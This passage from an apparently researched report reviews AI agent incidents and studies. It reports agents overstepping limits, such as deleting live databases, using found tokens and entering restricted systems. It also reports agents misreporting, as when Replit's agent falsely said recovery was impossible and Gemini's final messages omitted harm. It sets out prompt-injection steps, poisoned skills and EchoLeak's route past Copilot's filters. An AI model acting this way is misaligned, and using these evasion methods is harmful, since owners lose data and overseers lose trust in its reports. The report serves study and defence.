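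Exceeding the task's scope was more excusable in three earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration connected a test environment to the internet. Their instructions had wrongly described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. An agent may still notice such a mistake and stop. Bouke reports that Google's Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions during a similar evaluation, once it recognised that the target was real.

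### Evaluations and ordinary use

Both serious cases arose in tests, and most customers use agents under very different conditions. OpenAI and AISI had told their agents to hack something, with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off. Some of the tasks were impossible, or looked impossible to the agent. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and only one of Bouke's 22 incidents took place in a customer deployment. We can therefore infer very little from a rate such as 9 in 43 about how an agent will behave when someone asks it to fix a login page.

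But the count of one in 22 probably understates the problem in ordinary use. Bouke included an incident only if a developer, an evaluator or a public body had reported it first-hand, and a customer whose agent overstepped may have no reason to publish a report. METR believes that most of the 24 cases it took from public documents occurred during real use. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 17 of the 72 incidents with realised harm involved goal overreach (10) or a broken rule (7). At least four of the overreach cases came from developers' own evaluations, because only six overreach cases in the whole collection came from elsewhere. So at most 13 of the 72 incidents, a substantial minority, were cases of overreach or rule-breaking in ordinary use.

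The tests also matter because the same conditions arise outside them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) points out that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. Some of those tasks will be impossible, and some of the agents will have internet access. A customer's agent is much less likely to attack another company, but it may well use a colleague's login or unlock a protected file, as the agents in the continuation audits did.

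### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government health portals, including one for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected the access on August 11, and the incident became public on September 24. The Australian government opened an investigation. The incident is hard to classify. Bouke classes it as an evaluation and lists an exposed or shared credential among the conditions that made it possible.

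In Wang and colleagues' offline copy of the case, the five models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. The control sessions provide little evidence about the agents' judgment, because the researchers designed them so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm. The other 15 sessions, in which the saved sign-in did give access, are more informative.

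Suppose the user had asked for some health statistics, and the sign-in was left over from someone else's work. The credential works, but nobody meant the agent to have it, as with the administrator's password that the shop's agent found in an old script. A reasonable user would have expected the agent to read only the public pages, so the agent exceeded its scope by entering the restricted area, even though it broke no explicit rule.

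The answer changes if the user had signed in so that the agent could use the restricted area. Entering it would then be within scope, and any damage the agent did there in pursuit of the task would be harm within granted permissions. The agent would make the same clicks in both cases, so an investigator with only the browser's log could not tell them apart. The investigator would also need to know why the user had signed in.

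The case also shows that defining scope by what the user authorised leaves out the portal's owner, whose permission the user can't give. If OpenAI had instructed its agents to attack Hugging Face, the attack would have been within the scope of their task, but Hugging Face would still not have consented to it.

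## Harm done within granted permissions

An agent can stay on its task, use only the access its user gave it, and still destroy something valuable. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, most such incidents have one of two causes. The first is a wrong target, where the agent acts on the wrong environment, database, path, recipient, account or amount. One wallet agent sent tokens worth about $441,000 instead of 4 SOL, a small sum in cryptocurrency. The second is unchecked authority, where the agent does roughly what its user asked but takes a high-impact step without the confirmation, limit or narrower access that a human process would require. For example, some coding agents published internal screenshots in public repositories under employees' accounts. The two causes account for 44 of the 72 incidents with realised harm in Wang and colleagues' collection.

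A wrong target is usually easy to recognise afterwards, because someone meant one thing and the agent acted on another. Unchecked authority is harder to judge because organisations require different approvals. A bank may require two signatures for a step that one person at a small company takes alone, so taking that step without a second approval would be a failure only at the bank. Wang and colleagues also apply this label only when no other cause fits, so it is partly a catch-all.

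### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a small website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Grigorev describes this in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post on the newsletter alexeyondata. The site would share a cloud setup with DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Claude advised keeping the two separate, but sharing would save $5 to $10 a month.

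Grigorev managed the setup with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and told it to find and delete the duplicates.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file, as "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent run the command.

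The command deleted the platform's servers, its network and its database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic snapshots disappeared too. AWS support found one snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. The lasting cost was a support plan that adds about 10% to the cloud bill.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the destroy command could reach the course platform only after the old state file was restored. The danger came from the swap of the two files, which Grigorev did not notice. The case is a clear example of a wrong target within granted permissions, because the agent had valid access, its task was to delete things, and its user expected the command. It also shows that human oversight may add little protection, since Grigorev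 was paying attention and had already caught one mistake that evening. He accepts the blame and now runs every destructive command by hand.

### Replit and the code freeze

The Replit deletion is harder to classify. In July 2025, SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. SaaStr says it had not realised that development work and the live app used the same database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

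The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

The agent had valid access to the database, which suggests harm within granted permissions. But an agent that breaks an explicit rule exceeds its scope, so the classification depends on what the agent was doing when the records disappeared. If it set out to change the database, it broke the freeze. If it ran a routine check that happened to reset the live database, the immediate cause was a wrong target. SaaStr describes destructive commands that followed empty query results, which favours the view that the agent set out to change the database. Some of that description, including the claim that the agent "panicked", matches the agent's answers when Lemkin questioned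 it, and an agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence.

On the available evidence, exceeding scope is the better label, but the shared database determined how much damage the violation did. SaaStr notes that Replit's design had no way to enforce a freeze, so the rule existed only as text in the prompt. Within days, Replit announced separate databases for development and live use. According to its documentation, the agent now works on the development database and, for most apps, can view live data only through a read-only copy. With that arrangement, the same violation would have deleted test records instead of live data.

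### PocketOS and the found token

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted live data at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The company's founder describes the incident in a post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete live data.

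The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, but it also held the live database. In nine seconds, one request deleted the database and the backups stored on the same volume. The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Railway disputes one of Crane's claims, that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the difference obvious. Both agree that the old API deleted volumes immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

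PocketOS counts as exceeding scope because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or given it the token it used. But the damage came from choosing the wrong target. If the volume had really belonged only to staging, the agent would have overstepped just as far, but the rental companies would probably never have heard about it. A team that classifies the case only as overreach could miss simpler fixes, such as a narrower token or a delay before deletion.

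Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and its customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. The figure of three months of lost reservations is out of date because it comes from before the data was restored. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway kept separate disaster backups and that its staff restored the data in about an hour once its chief executive stepped in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the recovery two days after the loss.

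In all three deletions, a usable copy of the data survived, although the owner at first had reason to think the backups were useless or gone. Lemkin's agent had falsely told him so, Grigorev saw an empty list of snapshots, and Crane had Railway's warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Grigorev and Crane depended on copies that their own credentials could not reach, so the agents' commands had not destroyed those copies.

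### The disputed outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to WIXX's summary of that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and Amazon never published its internal report.

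Amazon blames user error. It says that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access rights) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says no customer contacted it about the interruption. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both versions without resolving the disagreement.

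The two versions are compatible. A person may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may then have used it to delete an environment it should have repaired. Amazon's statement does not describe what Kiro did, so it leaves the newspaper's central claim unanswered. If that claim is right, the incident is harm within granted permissions, because a person gave the agent its access, even if by mistake.

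Unchecked authority would be the natural label for this failure, but Amazon argues that the check was missing for everyone. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added after the outage, which supports its argument by suggesting that an engineer with the same role could previously have deleted the environment alone. It doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to do so. Only a comparison between people and agents with the same role could show that, and nobody has published one.

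### Rebuilding an incident beside a control

Arguments like the one over Kiro are hard to settle from reports, which describe the harmful command but rarely the conversation and tool outputs that came before it. Wang and colleagues' method, which they call ROGUE-AI, treats an incident report as a claim about cause and tests the claim by experiment. For Replit, the claim has five parts:

- Task: fix a broken search in a demo application.
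- Environment: a code repository under a freeze.
- Hazard: tests that use the live database.
- Action: the agent runs the tests.
- Harm: the loss of 1,206 live records.

The researchers build the environment twice, offline and with invented data. One copy contains the hazard. The other is a matched control, in which the tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same. For a model M, with H for the hazard and h for the harm, the effect of the hazard is:

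τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The term do(H) means that the researchers added the hazard, and do(¬H) means that they removed it. A higher failure rate with the hazard than without it supports the report's claim about the cause. In the Replit rebuild, the five models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions, a pooled difference of about 0.5. Results varied by model, and GPT-5.6-luna did not wipe the records in any of 66 sessions.

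AI agents write the rebuilds, and a model from another vendor reviews each one. A rebuild may not add any rule, pressure or hint that is not in the report. Before a real model runs, a scripted "reckless" agent must cause the harm in the copy with the hazard but not in the control. This confirms that the harm is possible and that it requires the hazard.

After each session, ordinary code inspects the files, database rows, payments and sent mail to determine whether harm occurred. The agent's own report does not count because it can be unreliable. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

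Wang and colleagues made 108 such rebuilds from 96 incidents and ran each model three times in every condition. Harm occurred in at most 1% of control sessions for any model. The study's headline figure, that 89% of the rebuilds reproduced the reported harm, combines three kinds of success. The five current models caused the harm at least once in 57 of the 108 rebuilds. Another 23 produced it only with older or weaker models, and 16 more did so after the researchers made changes, such as allowing more steps or restoring a product detail. So most of the reported harms can happen, and these current models still cause about half of them.

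### What changed the outcome

Differences in environment and task between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 rebuilds and none did in 51, so the outcome differed between models in only 39.

The five models were all fairly recent, and including the older models would have attributed a larger share to the model. Some of the variation between rebuilds also comes from whoever built them. When another AI agent rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the overall rate of harm was similar, but for 5 of the 11, the two sets disagreed about whether the incident recurred. Results for single incidents are therefore less reliable than the averages.

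To learn why agents took the harmful step, the researchers changed one thing at a time. For each model, they used only the 7 to 11 rebuilds it had already failed in at least two of three sessions, so the starting failure rates are high by design.

| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
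| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to finish exists, but the task does not mention it | 67% to 100% |
| The task names the safe way | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the note that gave both the hazard and its consequence said that running the tests would drop the production database. Across its rebuilds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with this kind of note, compared with 58% when the note gave only the hazard. The model could evidently avoid the harm when told that its next command would cause the loss. Repeating the rule helped far less, perhaps because an agent that doesn't realize that running tests could change a database has no reason to think the rule applies.

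The transcripts fit this explanation. A judge model read 164 harmful sessions of Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool output had already shown the hazard, but the agent never mentioned it in its own text before taking the harmful step.

Ignorance does not explain all of the harm. In the separate experiment that replayed 208 harmful steps, removing the task's request for the step, or its pressure to take it, at least halved the harm in 63 sessions. Adding a warning, wherever it appeared, did the same in 53. In another 42 sessions, the model took the step in at least four of five repeats, and no edit halved the harm, not even a warning immediately before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 37 of those 42 sessions.

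Wang and colleagues recommend such warnings as a protection, but their result is more useful for diagnosing the failure than for preventing it. Whoever writes the warning must already know that the tests drop the live database, and could give the tests another database instead. Warnings make more sense where a tool can detect the danger itself. For example, Terraform could list the live resources that a destroy command is about to remove.

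### The same incidents in shipped products

Most of the rebuilds ran in the researchers' own harness, which might make agents look worse than they do in the products people use. The researchers therefore ran rebuilds of ten destructive incidents in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, both unattended and with approval prompts off. In nine of the ten, including versions of the Replit, Terraform and Kiro deletions, neither agent caused harm in any session. In the Replit rebuild, both agents stopped to ask for permission because of the freeze.

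The tenth caused harm every time. It recreates an incident with Cowork, another Anthropic agent, in which a user's documents were stored in iCloud and the computer held only empty placeholders. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. In the recreation, a placeholder could pass the user's own check of the copies, so even an agent that carefully verified its work lost the files.

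These results lower the estimate of how often a current product repeats a well-known disaster, but each incident was tested in only three sessions. With the interval Wang and colleagues use, zero harmful sessions out of three is compatible with a true rate as high as 56%. The products' own protections also seem to explain little of the low rate of harm, since the same two models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions in the researchers' harness and in 3 of 30 in each product.

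Missing context may also be a reason for the low rates. No model reproduced the more elaborate cloud versions of the Terraform and Kiro deletions, which the researchers attribute to reports that omit what led the agent to the command. Grigorev's session, for example, included an aborted setup, a half-finished cleanup and a file that arrived partway through. A short reconstruction may leave out the confusion that made the real mistake likely.

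Models are also improving. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. It also avoided the placeholder deletion.

### When the owner intends the harm

An agent's owner can also use its access to harm other people on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told the model that it was doing defensive security work.

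METR, like Wang and colleagues, leaves deliberate misuse out of its catalogue because the agent did what its user wanted. This is reasonable in a study of why agents make mistakes, since a warning about the consequences would not deter someone who wants them. However, neither collection can show how common such misuse is. Kumar and colleagues include "misuse" in their registry as one of eight ways an incident can begin.

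## Prompt injection and malicious components

An attacker can also turn someone else's agent against its owner, sometimes just by writing text that the agent will read. On July 29, 2026, a GitHub account filed what looked like an ordinary bug report for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. GitHub hosts code and lets anyone with an account file such reports, called issues. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a second message in the issue's source text, inside a comment that GitHub never displays. This message instructed the AI agent that checks the project for duplicate issues to copy the project's access token to a place from which it could leak.

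### How text becomes an instruction

An attack of this kind has five steps:

1. The attacker puts text where an agent is likely to read it, such as an issue, a web page or an email.
2. A user or an automatic trigger gives the agent an ordinary task, such as sorting new issues.
3. The agent opens the content with a tool call, and the harness adds it to the prompt.
4. The model produces its next output from the whole prompt, which now holds the developer's instructions, the user's task and the attacker's text.
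5. If that output is a tool call that serves the attacker, the harness carries it out with the agent's permissions.

The attack succeeds or fails at the fourth step. Conventional software can keep data and commands apart there. A database, for instance, can accept a customer's name through a channel reserved for data and will never run it as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such channel and receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Nakibly and Babo explain that it has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. Labels that mark text as untrusted are part of the same sequence. Training can make a model likely to follow these labels but can't guarantee that it will.

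A model has to judge from cues whether to follow an instruction it reads. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained instructions aimed at AI systems. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, but in 1.1% when they received its HTML code, which can reveal that the instructions are hidden from human readers. Part of the difference arose only because many HTML pages were too long for the smaller models to process. In six trials, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

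Even a perfect label for untrusted text would not solve prompt injection, because agents often have to act on what strangers write. Nakibly and Babo describe a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent build the features players request. One player who requested a new command also asked, in hidden but plain English, for a million points and for secrecy during code review. The agent's job is to carry out players' requests, so it has to work out which parts the owner would accept.

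### Direct injection, indirect injection and malicious components

In a direct injection, the attacker gives the malicious text directly to the agent, for example as a customer chatting with a company's support agent. An indirect injection reaches the agent through something it reads while working for someone else. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes, the attacker then needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. An indirect injection targeted the duplicate-finding agent at Gemini CLI.

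Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, a malicious component reaches the agent because the user trusts and installs it. It may be an MCP server, a software package or a skill, which is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SkillGate* (2026) contrasts ordinary injections, which arrive in transient data, with skills, which stay installed and load repeatedly. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes one skill that, after a single use, made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

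Skills blur the distinction between prompt injection and malicious components because they consist largely of text. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classes a malicious instruction hidden inside a skill as prompt injection, even though the user trusted the skill. Wang and colleagues class an attack as a malicious component when the tool, server or package was itself malicious or changed after approval, so a poisoned skill counts as a malicious component under their rule. Their rule is more useful for choosing defences, because a model can learn to distrust instructions on a stranger's web page, but the user of a skill wants the agent to follow the skill's instructions.

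### Rerunning twelve public exploits

Researchers have demonstrated many prompt injections on real products, including EchoLeak. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve of these exploits and ran each three times on five current models. Harm occurred in only 2 of the 180 sessions.

That figure makes current models look safer than they are. The injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so about a third of those sessions did not test whether the model would follow it. Some rebuilds also lacked a product detail that the exploit needed. In four of the original exploits, the product's interface loaded an image in the agent's reply, which sent the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

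The researchers later reran eight of the exploits, after changes such as restoring these details. Five worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between zero and four worked on each of the five current models. Newer models seem to resist these attacks better, but at least one of them was still vulnerable to half of the exploits. The attacks were also public and their text stayed the same, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until it works, as competitors in red-team contests do.

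### When the user installs the attack

Malicious components caused far more harm in the same study. The table shows the share of sessions with harm for each model in three groups of rebuilds: 48 without an attacker, 43 in which the agent followed untrusted text, and 13 with a malicious component. The second group includes the public exploits, but almost all of the harm in that group came from other rebuilds.

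| Model | No attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

The contrast is clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected instructions but caused harm in 62% of sessions with a malicious component. In the latter sessions, the user asks the agent to install a skill or an MCP server, and the agent follows the setup steps and tool descriptions that come with it. Being able to spot injected instructions helps little here because the user asked for the component.

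The result held when the researchers repeated three of the component rebuilds with GPT-5.6-luna. The model ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 sessions. In 27 of 30 sessions, it used a tool whose description had changed after approval, with harmful results. In all 30 sessions with a mail server that secretly added a recipient, it sent mail through that server.

The mail server copies every message to the attacker, so any email the agent sends counts as harm, however carefully the model behaves. In such cases the rate measures the component more than the model. As with the other rebuilds, the risk in practice also depends on how often the hazard occurs, which here means how often people install malicious components.

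### Instructions planted on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses archived in October 2025. After adding a few thousand finds from two other sources, they confirmed 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems, about 87% of them invisible to human visitors. More than half were meant to produce garbage output, such as random numbers, and thousands were meant to keep AI systems from reusing content or to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions, and 157 were meant to trigger a harmful command, such as deleting data.

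These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers searched for known phrases. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 real résumés. More than 90% of those contained no explicit instruction, so a search for typical commands would probably miss most of them. The résumés also suggest that many people will try injection when the reward is obvious and trying takes little effort, although a résumé screener can do much less than an agent with shell access.

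Malicious prompt injections on the web are increasing from a low base. Google scanned several versions of the same web archive and found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most looked like experiments or pranks, and attackers had barely begun to use the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes attacks with more serious aims, including attempts at unauthorised payments and a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to win approval from an AI reviewer. Unit 42 calls such attacks "actively weaponized", and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against them. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of an attack like the advertisement's working on a deployed reviewer.

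The GitHub evidence is the most relevant to agents with system access, because agents there often hold credentials and can run commands. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They found 43 hidden attacks, about one in 3.3 million. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, and 24 targeted an agent that the project itself ran. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied how it worked.

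There may be few serious criminals behind these attacks. One account posted eleven of the 43 attacks, which asked agents to promote its own projects. Another six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, though a thief could use them too.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the attacks offline with simulated tools. Four of five current models never complied. GPT-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest, complied fully or partly with 8 of the 43. Its result may be the most relevant, because a small, fast model is a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43, which blocked those attacks but also left the agent's real task undone.

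All of these studies count attempts, and confirmed successes are much rarer. In Wang and colleagues' collection, prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks researchers demonstrated on products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents with realised harm. In one successful attack, a trader posted a message in Morse code, the chatbot Grok relayed it, and another agent transferred funds from a cryptocurrency wallet. In the rebuild, none of the five current models initially repeated the transfer, but Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, did.

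### Poisoned skills

Criminals have put more visible effort into malicious components than into prompt injection. On February 1, 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign, later named ClawHavoc, that spread malicious skills through ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw agent skills. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts. The skills installed programs that collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

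The malicious share of ClawHub's skills is less certain. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, and that a later Bitdefender scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *SkillGate* puts the 1,184 malicious skills at roughly 20% of those listed, but they would be about 11% of the 10,700 in Bitdefender's scan.

Counts of malicious skills also overstate the number of separate attacks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) notes that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors. Most of the 703 malicious skills collected for *MalSkillBench* came from a few large campaigns, which applied familiar methods of poisoning software packages to skills.

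Malicious skills also appear in registries other than ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claim to run security checks.

None of these counts measures how many people lost something. Download figures are a poor substitute because the ClawHavoc attackers inflated them to raise their skills' rankings. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 10 of the 72 incidents with realised harm involved an attacker. Two of those were prompt injection, so at most 8 involved malicious components, though a single incident of that type can have many victims.

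### Why there are so few confirmed victims of injection

Better resistance to injection explains part of the gap between attempts and victims. The rerun exploits and the GitHub replay support this, as does Khodayari and colleagues' finding that small open models followed planted instructions in 4.2% of trials, compared with 0.6% for closed commercial models. But resistance can't explain the gap over the whole period. Agents in 2025 ran on older models, yet Wang and colleagues' collection, which starts in January 2025, has only two injection cases with realised harm. Resistance is also incomplete, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". If resistance were the main reason for the gap, the logs of deployed agents would show many encounters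 with planted instructions but few successful injections, mostly on small or old models.

A second possibility is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and poisoned software. The studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024, when few agents had much access, but newer evidence is consistent with them. Criminals published more than a thousand malicious skills in one campaign, while more than a year of GitHub activity contained 43 hidden attacks. This explanation has the strongest support of the four, because it fits what happened in both 2025 and 2026 and explains why malicious skills are popular with attackers.

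It also implies that injection could become more common even if the models get no worse. Google expects more and better attacks as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. If injection is rare because attackers have easier routes, attempts should increase as agents gain access to more money and data. The evidence so far is mixed. Google's count of malicious web injections rose by a third in three months, but the monthly number of attacks on GitHub from June to September 2026 was 4, 5, 8 and 4, excluding the eleven posts from one account.

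Victims may also fail to notice an attack, especially data theft, which leaves the original data in place. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 44 of the 76 demonstrated injections disclosed data. The agent's final message may not mention the theft. On GitHub, 34 of the 43 attacks were still readable in November 2026, and only one attacked project had removed the text. This shows that an attack could go unnoticed, but not that any did. The projects know when each attack appeared, so they could check their agents' logs for what happened next, much as Anthropic searched its transcripts for intrusions. Decoy credentials that raise an alarm when used would help catch future thefts.

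Finally, the catalogues may miss cases that victims do know about. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve agents. Poor reporting also affects accidents, so it can explain the low share of injection only if it hides attacks more than accidents. That is plausible, since a founder who loses a database may post about it, while a company that leaks its customers' data has legal reasons to say little. Confidential records from insurers and incident-response firms could show whether the catalogues are missing injection cases, because injection would then account for a much larger share of those records than of the catalogues. Thefts that nobody noticed would be absent from both, and only a search of the agents' logs could find them.

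## Data exfiltration

Data exfiltration can result from any of the failures described so far. It can happen only when the agent has access to private data, a reason to move that data, and a channel to someone who should not see it.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a similar combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. His list describes attacks, but replacing malicious text with "a reason to move the data" makes it cover accidents too, because the user's own request can supply the reason.

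Suppose the agent that repairs auth.ts can read a cloud key on the developer's machine, has internet access, and finds a comment in a code package asking for the key. If the developer keeps the key on another machine, the agent may obey the comment but has nothing to send. If the model ignores the comment, it has no reason to move the key. If a sandbox blocks the network, as Codex's does by default, the agent may try to send the key, but the attempt fails. The chance of a leak in a given session is therefore a product:

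P(leak) = P(access) × P(reason | access) × P(channel | access and reason)

Data exfiltration requires access to the data, a reason for the agent to send it, and a channel to send it through, so removing any one of these prevents it. A team can remove access to a particular key by taking it off the machine. The reason is harder to remove, because it depends on how the model responds to everything it reads, including legitimate requests. Channels are easy to overlook because many ordinary features can carry data out, such as the image in a chat window used in EchoLeak.

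### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot in January 2025 and later described it in Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in detail in *EchoLeak*. The attacker emails an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were an ordinary business request to a human reader. When the employee later asks Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieves the email along with company documents and puts both in the same prompt. It then follows the email's instructions and produces an answer containing an image whose web address includes confidential data. The chat window loads the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker's server as part of the request.

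Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee never clicks on anything malicious. The employee does still have to use Copilot (Kumar et al.).

Microsoft had three relevant barriers. A classifier checked incoming text for injections. Two others were meant to stop data from leaving: a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. The email's wording evaded the classifier, the link used a format that the filter did not recognise, and the attack got around the browser rule by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service. Even if the browser rule had held, the attack could still have worked on an employee who clicked the link.

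None of these barriers limited Copilot's access, so it could read the employee's internal files while a stranger's email was in its prompt. Reddy and Gujral treat this as a violation of least privilege and recommend keeping outside content strictly separate from internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, which makes it safer but less useful.

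Microsoft took five months to repair the Copilot flaw. It tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim waited for Microsoft to finish before publishing its findings in June.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. But Kumar and colleagues classify it as demonstrated rather than realised harm, because no source documents a customer who lost data. Only 2 of the 199 responsible disclosures in their registry (flaws that researchers reported to the vendor) count as realised harm. Counting only documented harm is sensible, because otherwise EchoLeak would have the same status as the Replit deletion.

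There could still be undocumented victims, because the email also instructed Copilot not to mention it. A victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, so customers had little to report. Microsoft was better placed to check, because the stolen data passed through one of its own services. It told Goldman that it had addressed the issue "before our customers were impacted", but did not say in that statement how it knew.

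Wang and colleagues rebuilt EchoLeak but could not reproduce the leak. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models they tried, flagged the injected request as an attack and refused it. This is encouraging for newer models but is weak evidence about Copilot in early 2025, which used a different model and different surrounding software.

### Internal screenshots on public pages

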